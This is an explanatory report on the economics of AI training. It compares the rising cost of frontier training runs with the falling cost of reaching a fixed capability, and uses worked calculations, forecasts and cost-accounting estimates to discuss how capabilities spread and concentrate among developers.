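# Rising frontier training costs and the falling cost of a fixed AI capability

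## The two cost curves and the terms needed to read them

The most capable AI models cost more to train each year, while a model only as good as one of their predecessors costs less. GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual marker for the rising cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put its final training run, the long computation that produced the finished model, at about $40 million. The falling cost shows most plainly in an older and humbler task, the labelling of photographs. In 2017 the lowest cost on record for training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that researchers use as a common test, was $1,112.60. By 2021 it was $4.59, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), from a Stanford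 University project that tracks the field. (The report's text calls this a 223-fold fall; its dollar figures work out at about 242.)

These figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. The $40 million comes from a series that tracks the cost of frontier models and moves on to new ones as they appear. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable in existence when it is released. The ImageNet series tracks the cost of reaching the same level of performance in each later year. A level of performance held constant over time is a fixed capability. GPT-4's level in March 2023 would be another example.

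### What a training run buys

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, computers set the parameters by repeatedly passing examples through the model, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

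A developer who wants more training compute can run more chips side by side, use better chips, or train for longer. Frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, further growth in training compute has to come from using more chips or better ones.

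Developers pay for all this because of scaling laws. Experiments on many kinds of model have found that error falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. The returns diminish, so each further step of improvement requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount. That is the main reason frontier costs grow exponentially. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish performance from capabilities, which matters for risk. They use "performance" to mean a hard measure, such as error on a test set, that improves continuously. A capability is a kind of problem the model can solve in the world, and it may appear abruptly.

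Compute alone is not enough. Large training runs are hard to engineer and need skilled people, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. Not every gain comes from scale, either. An essay on software progress, written as its author's own view for an Epoch AI newsletter, notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely explanation.

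### Three quantities that all pass for "the cost of AI"

News coverage focuses on the cost of the newest frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that, in 2023 dollars, training cost $2 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, $40 million for GPT-4, and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Cottier and colleagues found that frontier training costs have grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives a rate of 3.5 times a year.

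All of these dollar figures are amortized training costs. Chips remain useful after a run ends, so the figures include only the share of the hardware's value that the run used up, plus energy. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware for GPT-4 outright would cost $800 million, twenty times the amortized figure. The amortized cost is useful for studying the economics of making a model, and the purchase price for studying who can enter the business, though a newcomer may be able to rent hardware instead.

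The amortized figure also leaves out research staff and the compute used for experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments. Including that extra compute brings a whole development project to between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, according to the same study. A company's total computing bill is larger still. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Comparing the cost of one firm's final run with another firm's total budget therefore gives a very large but largely uninformative ratio. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to this kind of comparison in an interview with ChinaTalk, denying that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made for $6 million something that cost other companies billions.

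The cost of training a model that matches an older one is a different quantity. ImageNet is the clearest example, but there are also examples among language models. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million in rented computing to train in 2020, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later that it had reached the same performance for a tenth of the price. The second figure is a vendor's claim about its own work, and the first depends on the estimation method. Epoch AI's amortized estimate for the same GPT-3 run is less than half as high.

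Estimates of how fast the cost of equal capability is falling depend on how "equal" is defined. ImageNet accuracy, for example, can be measured in two ways. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the program's single best guess is right, while top-5 accuracy counts it if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. The 93% figure must be top-5 accuracy, because the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) gives 90.2% as the best top-1 result as of January 2021. No single score captures everything a language model can do, and developers can tune a cheap model to do well on a public benchmark without making it as useful as the model it appears to match. Estimates based on benchmarks may therefore somewhat overstate the fall in cost.

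Customers usually pay to use a model by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of around 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025. Both figures measure the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. The developer trains a model once and then runs it for every query, and the price must cover the cost of running it plus whatever margin the seller can get. Competition can lower that price even in a year when training gets no cheaper.

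### Why matching an older model gets cheaper

The fall in the cost of training to a fixed capability has two causes. One is hardware price-performance, the number of computing operations that a dollar buys. The other is software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, which comes from better algorithms and better data. (Much of the literature says "algorithmic progress", a name that hides the part played by data.) Pilz and colleagues write the relation as one function inside another:

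p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance that results. For a fixed p, the cost is easier to see as a fraction:

cost = operations needed ÷ operations per dollar

Software progress shrinks the top of the fraction and cheaper hardware enlarges the bottom, so the yearly factors multiply. According to the rates Pilz and colleagues quote, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.41 a year, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% on ImageNet every nine months, a factor of 2.52 a year. The product is about 3.6 a year, or roughly 160 over four years. The recorded cost fell by a factor of about 242 from 2017 to 2021, or 3.9 a year. The two results agree fairly well, given that the quoted rates are averages over longer periods and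 the dollar series includes only the cheapest result in each year.

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). The gain was uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For software, the Epoch AI newsletter essay's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author admits the guess might differ on another day. Multiplying these software figures by 1.49 gives a yearly fall in cost of about 15 times, with a range of 3 to 75. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about software. Amodei's figure in the ChinaTalk interview, roughly 4 times a year, is near the bottom of the range. He has inside knowledge of training costs, but he was also arguing that a competitor's cheap model was not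 unusual.

The multiplication assumes that a software improvement saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some improvements seem to save a larger share in larger runs. Where this effect is strong, a developer with a modest budget who retrains an old model gets less than the headline factor, and firms with the largest runs get more.

Cheaper chips also affect the cost of frontier training. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Dividing that by the 1.49 gives 3.4, close to the dashboard's figure of 3.5 for the growth in training costs. Frontier spending rises because developers increase compute much faster than chips get cheaper. Amodei explains in an essay on his website that a more intelligent system is worth so much that companies put any efficiency gain entirely into training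 a smarter model, and then spend more as well. Pilz and colleagues call the two uses of greater efficiency the access effect, which lets more actors afford a given capability, and the performance effect, which lets a given budget buy more capability.

### Three ways to obtain a capability

An organisation that wants a model of a certain strength can train one, download one, or pay for access to one. It can download one if a developer has published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Paid access is usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send queries to a model on the developer's machines.

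Of the ways to get access to an AI capability, only training a model depends directly on the cost of training. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, cost about $50 million. Someone who downloads the model pays none of that and needs only enough hardware to run it. This route depends on whether developers publish their models and how capable the published models are. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. API customers can use a frontier model as soon as its developer puts it on sale, however much it cost to train.

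The routes also differ in who keeps control. A developer selling access can charge for it, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. A developer that publishes the parameters permanently gives up these powers, as Pilz and colleagues stress. They count theft as a further route, and a thief also avoids paying for training. Training costs still matter indirectly on every route, because cheaper training lets more companies afford to give a model away or undercut a rival's price.

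Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to train the teacher. A follower, meaning a developer that reaches a capability after a frontier developer has shown it, can therefore train a model cheaply if it has access to the outputs of a stronger model that someone else has paid to train. Estimates of the cost of matching an older model are lower when they include distilled models, and they then describe a follower's position better than that of a developer starting from nothing.

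### What depends on the answer

Taken alone, the rising curve suggests that frontier development will become concentrated in fewer organisations. Cottier and colleagues expect that only the best-funded organisations will be able to finance frontier models if the growth continues. The falling curve, together with open weights and paid access, suggests that capabilities will spread. Whether both happen at once is an empirical question, and so is the length of the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and others obtaining it. The same two curves could accompany a lag of a few months or several years, with very different consequences.

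The other open question is whether severe harm comes mainly from the newest models or from any model above a certain level of capability. If it comes mainly from the newest models, a government could cover most of the risk by supervising a handful of companies. Otherwise, the number of people who hold a dangerous model grows every year, and rules for the leading developers cover a shrinking share of them. Whether rules should apply to the leading developers or to any model with a given capability depends on which description is closer to the truth, and on what anyone can usefully do during the lag.

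## Theoretical models of how falling costs spread and concentrate capability

Capability can spread and concentrate at the same time, because a cheaper way of training AI helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) made this argument about data rather than money in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. If AI systems could learn from fewer examples, a small firm could build things it could not build before, but a large firm using the same technique would also get a better system, and may have more to gain from it. Companies with huge datasets would therefore not necessarily lose their advantage. Pilz and colleagues later applied the argument to spending on compute, and credit the earlier paper with many of the ideas.

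### Where the two effects come from

Pilz and colleagues fold the two steps from dollars to performance, f_h and f_a, into a single function f_c, which changes from year to year:

p = f_c(i, t) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here t is the year. More money buys more performance, and any given sum buys more performance than it did the year before:

f_c(i, t+1) > f_c(i, t)

That inequality is the performance effect. Tucker and colleagues, in their version, add the step needed to derive the access effect. If performance rises smoothly with spending, and $1 million now buys more performance than it used to, then some smaller sum must buy exactly what $1 million bought before. On a graph of performance against spending, the whole curve has moved up, which is the same as moving left.

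These models don't determine how large either effect is. Pilz and colleagues describe their curves as conceptual and make no claim about the slopes. The form of the improvement matters too, and Tucker and colleagues compare two possibilities. An improvement might have the effect of giving every developer the same amount of extra data, f(d + c), where d is the data a developer already has and c is the addition. Or it might multiply what each developer has, f(a × d). With diminishing returns, a fixed addition helps a developer with little data a great deal and one with a lot hardly at all, so it narrows the gap. A multiplier leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A yearly factor for software progress assumes a multiplier. Scale-dependent improvements, which save a larger share of compute in larger runs, widen the ratio.

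### Following one capability through three kinds of actor

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with an unspecified "Capability X", which a model acquires once its performance passes a certain level. They imagine three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier forward. Secondary actors, such as a big company adding AI tools to its products, spend substantial sums but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations.

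At first, nobody can afford the performance that Capability X requires. As efficiency improves, large investors are the first to reach it, followed by secondary actors and eventually individuals. By then, the large investors are far past that level and may have found a Capability Y that nobody else has. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a new capability the "critical period", because governments can use it to prepare. Without rigorous testing, a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until the model is in wide use, which wastes part of this period.

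The order in which the actors arrive is close to being true by construction. Everyone faces the same function f_c, so whoever spends most gets the best model, and an improvement that everyone shares cannot change the ranking. (Specialised models are an exception that Pilz and colleagues allow. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, so a developer with a modest budget could be first to a narrow capability.) The interesting questions are how long each step takes and whether the simplifying assumptions hold. There are three of them:

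- Each actor's budget stays constant.
- Every actor benefits equally from each gain in efficiency.
- Each actor can use only the models it trains itself.

Pilz and colleagues then drop all three assumptions. Dropping either of the first two favours the leaders, while dropping the third mostly favours everyone else.

### When budgets grow: a worked example

Constant budgets are the least realistic of these assumptions. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest firms. Pilz and colleagues modelled large investors as doubling their spending on training every two years, a factor of 1.41 a year. Cottier and colleagues later estimated that the leaders' spending grew much faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year.

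An illustrative calculation shows what this does to the lag. Start with a frontier run that costs $40 million, as GPT-4's did. Let the cost of frontier runs grow by a factor g = 2.4 a year, and let the cost of a fixed capability fall by a factor d = 4.14 a year, of which 3 comes from software and 1.38 from hardware. (Epoch AI's more recent figure for hardware, 1.49, would raise d to 4.47.) Then, in millions of dollars:

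cost of the frontier run in year T = 40 × g^T

cost of matching that run L years later = 40 × g^T ÷ d^L

After three years, the frontier run costs about $553 million, and matching the original model's capability costs about $0.56 million. The two costs started equal and now differ by a factor of about 980.

An actor with a constant budget of $1 million can match the original model once d^L reaches 40, which takes ln 40 ÷ ln 4.14, or 2.6 years. It can match the frontier model of year three once d^L reaches 553, which takes 4.4 years from the day that model appears. The actor trains a better model every year, but its lag grows by ln g ÷ ln d, or about 0.62 years, for each year that the frontier advances.

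A follower that can raise money does much better. Suppose its budget is always a tenth of the leader's and grows just as fast. Waiting now helps it twice over, because the target gets cheaper by a factor of d each year while its own budget grows by a factor of g:

L = ln 10 ÷ ln(gd) ≈ 1.0 year

This lag stays the same however expensive the frontier becomes. The frontier's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better software, grows almost tenfold a year (gd = 9.9), so each tenfold disadvantage in budget adds about a year to the lag. With a hundredth of the leader's budget, the lag is about two years, and with a thousandth, it is about three.

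Faster growth in frontier spending therefore leaves actors whose budgets do not keep pace further behind, but it does not by itself lengthen the leader's head start over a well-financed rival. If spending grows 3.5 times a year, Epoch AI's rate, the actor with $1 million waits longer for the year-three model, 5.2 years, while the follower with a tenth of the leader's budget lags by less, 0.9 years.

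Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that spending cannot keep growing indefinitely. If the budgets of the leader and the follower both stopped growing, the follower's lag would settle at 1.6 years, and the lag of the actor with $1 million would stop lengthening. A follower whose budget kept growing after the leader's stopped would eventually catch up.

The results depend heavily on the rate of software progress, some much more than others. The table holds g at 2.4 and the hardware factor at 1.38, and varies only the software factor, from 2 to 50 a year, which is the Epoch AI newsletter essay's interval.

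| Software factor per year | Cost of the original capability after three years | $1 million actor matches the original model | $1 million actor matches the year-three frontier model | Lag with a tenth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.9 million | after 3.6 years | after 6.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 | $0.56 million | after 2.6 years | after 4.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 10 | $15,000 | after 1.4 years | after 2.4 years | 0.7 years |
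| 50 | $120 | after 0.9 years | after 1.5 years | 0.5 years |

*Illustrative figures. The wait for the year-three model runs from the day it appears.*

From the top row to the bottom, the cost after three years falls by a factor of more than 15,000, while the well-financed follower's lag falls by a factor of less than three. A poor estimate of software progress may therefore be good enough to predict how soon a rival company will catch up, but not when an individual could train a given model. It is hard to believe that anyone could train a model of GPT-4's standard for $120 after three years, which is a reason to doubt that a rate near the top of the interval can persist for that long.

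A smooth yearly factor is a simplification. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues note that better algorithms usually arrive as separate innovations. Batch normalization and residual connections, for example, changed how programmers build and train image-recognition networks. The lag for any one capability could therefore be much longer or shorter than the formula's value, depending on whether a large innovation arrives soon after the capability first appears.

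### When methods and chips are not shared

The leading developers employ many of the best researchers, so they tend to find better algorithms first, and they have become less willing to publish them. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Others then have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the method, or discover it themselves. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips. Outsiders can rent some of these, but the companies' own teams probably pay less and get them earlier.

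In the worked example, if secrecy delayed the follower's access to every software improvement by a year, its lag would rise from 1.0 to about 1.5 years. The lag would grow by only about half a year because better chips and a growing budget would still help the follower in the meantime. The actor with $1 million has a fixed budget, so its wait for the original model would rise by more, from 2.6 to 3.4 years.

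These delays are based on the assumption that the leader's rate of progress stays the same. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility in a footnote that AI models might become good enough to speed up research on chips and algorithms. The leader would then have the best automated researchers as well as the most compute, and its efficiency could grow faster than anyone else's. In the example, the leader would have a higher d than its followers, and the previously constant lag would start to grow.

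### When others can use a model they did not train

The third assumption matters most for small actors. An individual who can buy access to a frontier model, or download one, doesn't need to wait until training becomes affordable. If the follower with a tenth of the leader's budget publishes its model's parameters, the actor with $1 million gets a model equal to the year-three frontier model after one year instead of 4.4.

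Cheaper training makes open release more likely. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that as costs fall, a model eventually comes within reach of an organisation willing to give it away. The first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion cost $600,000 to train, and its developer released it openly. A capability can therefore spread once a developer willing to release it can afford the training, which may cost far more than an ordinary user could pay. Everyone else waits at most until they can afford to train the capability themselves, and release decisions and thefts determine how much sooner they get it.

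Paid access affects the leader's position differently, because one company can still control a capability that is very widely used.

### What a lead in performance is worth

So far the leader's advantage has meant better performance, or the same performance sooner. How much that is worth depends on the task.

Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has barely improved them since. At a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up and the leader's advantage shrinks. The ceiling may be practical rather than technical. A voice-controlled device that has to understand a fixed set of commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. Steeply diminishing returns have much the same effect. Technical ceilings may be far off for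 most uses, however. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which only a simplified experiment reached a point of no further improvement.

Even close to a ceiling, small gains can be valuable. Tucker and colleagues show this with a system that performs a task correctly with probability p. The expected number of tasks it completes before its first error is

p ÷ (1 − p)

A system with 99% accuracy completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes 999. If the leader is at 99.9% and a follower at 99%, a shared improvement that cuts both error rates tenfold shrinks the accuracy gap from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points but widens the gap in tasks completed before an error from 900 to 9,000. Whether the follower has caught up depends on what the user needs. The remaining difference hardly matters for a content filter, but for a long chain of steps in which one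 mistake spoils the result, the leader may be further ahead than before.

Threshold effects favour the leader more clearly. Some products are worth little until performance passes a certain level, and Tucker and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. If an improvement takes only one or two firms past that level, they have the market to themselves until others follow. Pilz and colleagues expect a similar temporary monopoly when a new capability appears, although they add that most thresholds are steep slopes rather than sudden jumps. The monopoly lasts as long as the lag, so in the worked example it would last about a year if the nearest rival had a tenth of the leader's budget.

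Winner-take-all effects can preserve a leader's position even after its model is no longer better than its rivals' models. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, Google was building its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which makes it harder for customers to switch to an equally good competitor. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale, or for tactics that keep smaller rivals out. In the pure case that Tucker and colleagues describe, market share depends only on who is first. A shared improvement doesn't change the ranking, so the leader keeps its market share.

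Large firms may also benefit more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that raises user engagement by 5%, which is worth far more to a company with hundreds of millions of users than to a start-up with the same system. The larger company can therefore earn more revenue from equal performance and use it to fund its next training run.

In zero-sum competition, the value comes from beating an opponent. Algorithmic trading works this way, and lawsuits and competition for an audience's attention largely do too. A trader with a tiny speed advantage can take the whole profit, so the leader keeps most of the reward even when diminishing returns have made the gap between models very small.

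Ceilings work against the leader, while thresholds, winner-take-all effects and zero-sum competition work in its favour. Nobody has a formula for the net result, and Heim and Pilz call it "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve. Near a ceiling, one company might keep nearly all the customers even though dozens of others had equally capable models. A regulator would then be wrong to infer from the extreme market concentration that the capability was scarce. The ceiling would also leave the leader without a better model to defend against misuse of the others.

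### A forecast from March 2024

Scharre used the same kind of arithmetic to forecast actual costs, starting from an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022. He took his rates from research by Epoch AI and others. Frontier training costs double every 9.7 months (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 13.5), chip price-performance doubles every 2.1 years (1.6 to 2.91), and software progress halves the compute needed for a fixed capability every 8.4 months (5.3 to 13). At these rates, frontier costs rise by a factor of 2.36 a year, and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3.74 (1.39 from chips × 2.69 from software). Both factors are a little lower than in the worked example.

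His main result was that the cost of any given capability would fall roughly a thousandfold in five years. The central rates give a factor of about 740. The slow ends of both the hardware and software intervals give about 80, and the fast ends give about 22,000, so the thousandfold figure is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. On the central projection, a model equal to GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 by 2026. A frontier model of 2026 would cost $1.5 billion, and matching it would cost $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031.

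Scharre expected an oligopoly at the frontier. If costs kept doubling at the same rate, a frontier training run would cost $3.6 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2030. He judged that large corporations could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff justified it, so private companies would reach their limit in the late 2020s. After that, perhaps only the United States, China and the European Union could pay. He did not think such growth was sustainable, and he also projected costs with a doubling time that lengthens by 1.5 months each year, a figure he acknowledged was arbitrary. Under this projection, a frontier run would cost $1.2 billion in 2027 and $4.3 billion in 2030, and private companies could afford one until the mid-2030s.

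The forecast also covers actors who cannot buy new chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Scharre considered the extreme case in which the controls work perfectly and a restricted developer never gets chips better than those of 2020. The developer's cost penalty then doubles every 2.1 years as everyone else's hardware improves. It is nearly fourfold in 2024 and about tenfold in 2027, and keeping up with the frontier soon becomes unaffordable. The restricted developer still benefits from software progress, though, and Scharre concluded that it could train models that match the frontier models of two to three years earlier.

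His rates support that lag for a developer willing to spend as much as the frontier model originally cost. Offsetting a tenfold penalty takes 3.3 halvings of 8.4 months each, or 2.3 years. Each further year without new chips adds four months to the lag. A developer with a smaller budget would be further behind.

Two of Scharre's examples, however, understate the cost of catching up under his assumptions. In one, the cost to a restricted developer of matching the 2026 frontier falls from over $10 billion to around $50 million in four years. In the other, the cost of matching the 2028 frontier falls from $120 billion to $600 million. He attributes both falls, each about 200-fold, to software progress alone, but a halving every 8.4 months gives only about a 52-fold fall in four years. The figures fit software and hardware progress combined, and a restricted developer does not have the hardware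 gains. With software progress alone, the costs would be closer to $200 million and $2.3 billion, which far fewer organisations could pay.

The lag could also be longer if leading companies kept their methods secret, as Scharre warned, or if linking large numbers of old chips proved harder than he assumed. Smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and better Chinese chips would shorten it. So would open-weight models, and Chinese laboratories could already download the best of these in 2024.

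## Accounting estimates of what frontier training costs

Forecasts of frontier training costs start from an estimate of what a past run cost. Developers rarely publish that figure, so outsiders work it out from the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the price of hardware. Cottier and colleagues did this for models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, which provides a baseline for judging newer figures. From a database of 796 notable models, they selected the 41 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. This defines the frontier by compute rather than capability, and the two definitions no longer select the same models.

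### From chip-hours to dollars

The basic unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. To price chip-hours, Cottier and colleagues first work out the purchase cost of the hardware. Each chip needs a server with memory, ordinary processors and internal connections, and the servers need a network. Nvidia's list prices suggest that a server costs about 1.64 times as much as the AI chips inside it, and the network adds another 23% to the server cost. A $10,000 chip therefore requires about $20,200 of hardware, including the chip itself.

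The method assumes that this hardware loses value as fast as price-performance improves, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72% after one year. If the run in this example starts a year after the chips became available, the hardware is worth about $14,600 per chip. The run then uses up part of that value:

amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

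The yearly rate of depreciation is 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.32. Dividing a year's depreciation by 8,760 hours gives 54 cents per chip-hour, so a run of 10 million chip-hours would cost $5.4 million before energy. The method calculates the energy cost by multiplying the chip-hours by the power the hardware draws, an allowance for cooling and power distribution in the data centre, and the price of electricity.

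On average, the AI chips make up 44% of the cost of a final run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

As a check, Cottier and colleagues also multiplied the chip-hours by cloud rental prices for the same hardware. The resulting costs were about twice as high on average, which they expected because frontier developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. The growth rates were nearly the same. This helps test the hardware prices, but it can't reveal an error in the chip-hours, because both methods use the same figures for those.

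Google's chips, called TPUs, are the hardest to price because Google has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues averaged two estimates, one from likely manufacturing costs and one from the prices of comparable Nvidia chips. The depreciation rate is also uncertain. With the faster improvement in price-performance that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the estimated cost of each hour on new hardware would be about a fifth higher. The model also leaves out the costs of the data centre building and of acquiring training data. Omitting the building may matter substantially, since Epoch AI attributes only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre to servers. However, some of the other 40% is probably networking and energy, which the model includes.

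### The baseline and the billion-dollar forecast

A line fitted through the 41 estimates gives the growth rate of 2.4 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), or a doubling about every nine months. Using cloud prices instead gives 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1). Excluding the models trained on TPUs changes the rate more than switching to cloud prices does. The costs of the remaining 22 models grew by a factor of about 3 a year (2.4 to 3.7).

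GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the sample, at $40 million in March 2023. Extending the trend from there, Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The low and high ends of their range for the growth rate would give roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion. They thought a run might reach $1 billion sooner, partly because Amodei had said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to that much on a single run that year.

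Grok 4, which is outside the sample, can be used to check the growth rate. If the cost of the most expensive training run had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about $305 million by July 2025. At the 3.5 times a year on Epoch AI's dashboard, it would have reached about $730 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million, which corresponds to growth of about 3 times a year. Two uncertain estimates can't establish a trend, but 2.4 looks somewhat low for the largest runs since GPT-4. The older sample includes systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero and the image generator DALL-E, whereas the training compute on Epoch AI's dashboard is for language models since 2020. For language models, a rate of 3 to 3.5 is probably the better guide.

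Public data on training runs is scarce after Grok 4. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive known run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Grok 4 had already reached about that level a year earlier, whereas the baseline would have passed $700 million by July 2026. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so the apparent pause may come from missing data. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say whether a billion-dollar run has already happened.

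### Buying the hardware or renting it

The $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware is twenty times the amortized cost because a run occupies the hardware for only a small part of its useful life. If a three-month run uses chips that became available two years earlier, then by the formula the hardware has already lost nearly half its value, and the run uses up about 8% of what remains, or 4% of the original price.

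The purchase price is a barrier only to a developer that has to own its hardware. A newcomer that rents pays the cloud price instead of the purchase price or the amortized cost. If GPT-4 followed the average for cloud prices, renting the chips for its final run would have cost about $80 million, a tenth of the purchase price.

Renting removes the capital barrier when a cloud company already has a large enough cluster and will let it for only a few months. Many developers rent, including OpenAI, which Epoch AI notes owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. At the largest scale, though, suppliers usually want a long commitment, so a developer that rents must still commit a large sum. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic cannot leave most of its largest compute deals unless the supplier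 breaks the terms, and that several last into the 2030s. One exception is a deal with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, for up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. These cover serving customers as well as research and training, so they are far larger than the price of entering the business. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and pays significantly more for capacity at short notice. A newcomer wanting a frontier-sized cluster would therefore have to persuade a supplier, well in advance, that it could keep paying for years.

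Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic's expansion as evidence that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute. That may well be right for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, but Anthropic's expansion is much weaker evidence about a company with no revenue yet.

### What surrounds the final run

Cottier and colleagues estimated the whole development cost, including experiments, failed attempts and staff, of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. With staff equity included, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, and the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284. The staff figures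 are the least certain part of the study because they depend on guesses about how much of each contributor's time went into the model, with a median of 20% for three of the four.

Later evidence suggests that more compute is used outside the final training run than this study assumed, at least when the accounts cover a whole company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and so counted the research compute as $2 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

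The tenth is a separate estimate that depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range shows how uncertain outside estimates are, even for a famous training run. These figures are based on rental prices, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's $40 million.

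Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
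|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

*The last column multiplies the two before it.*

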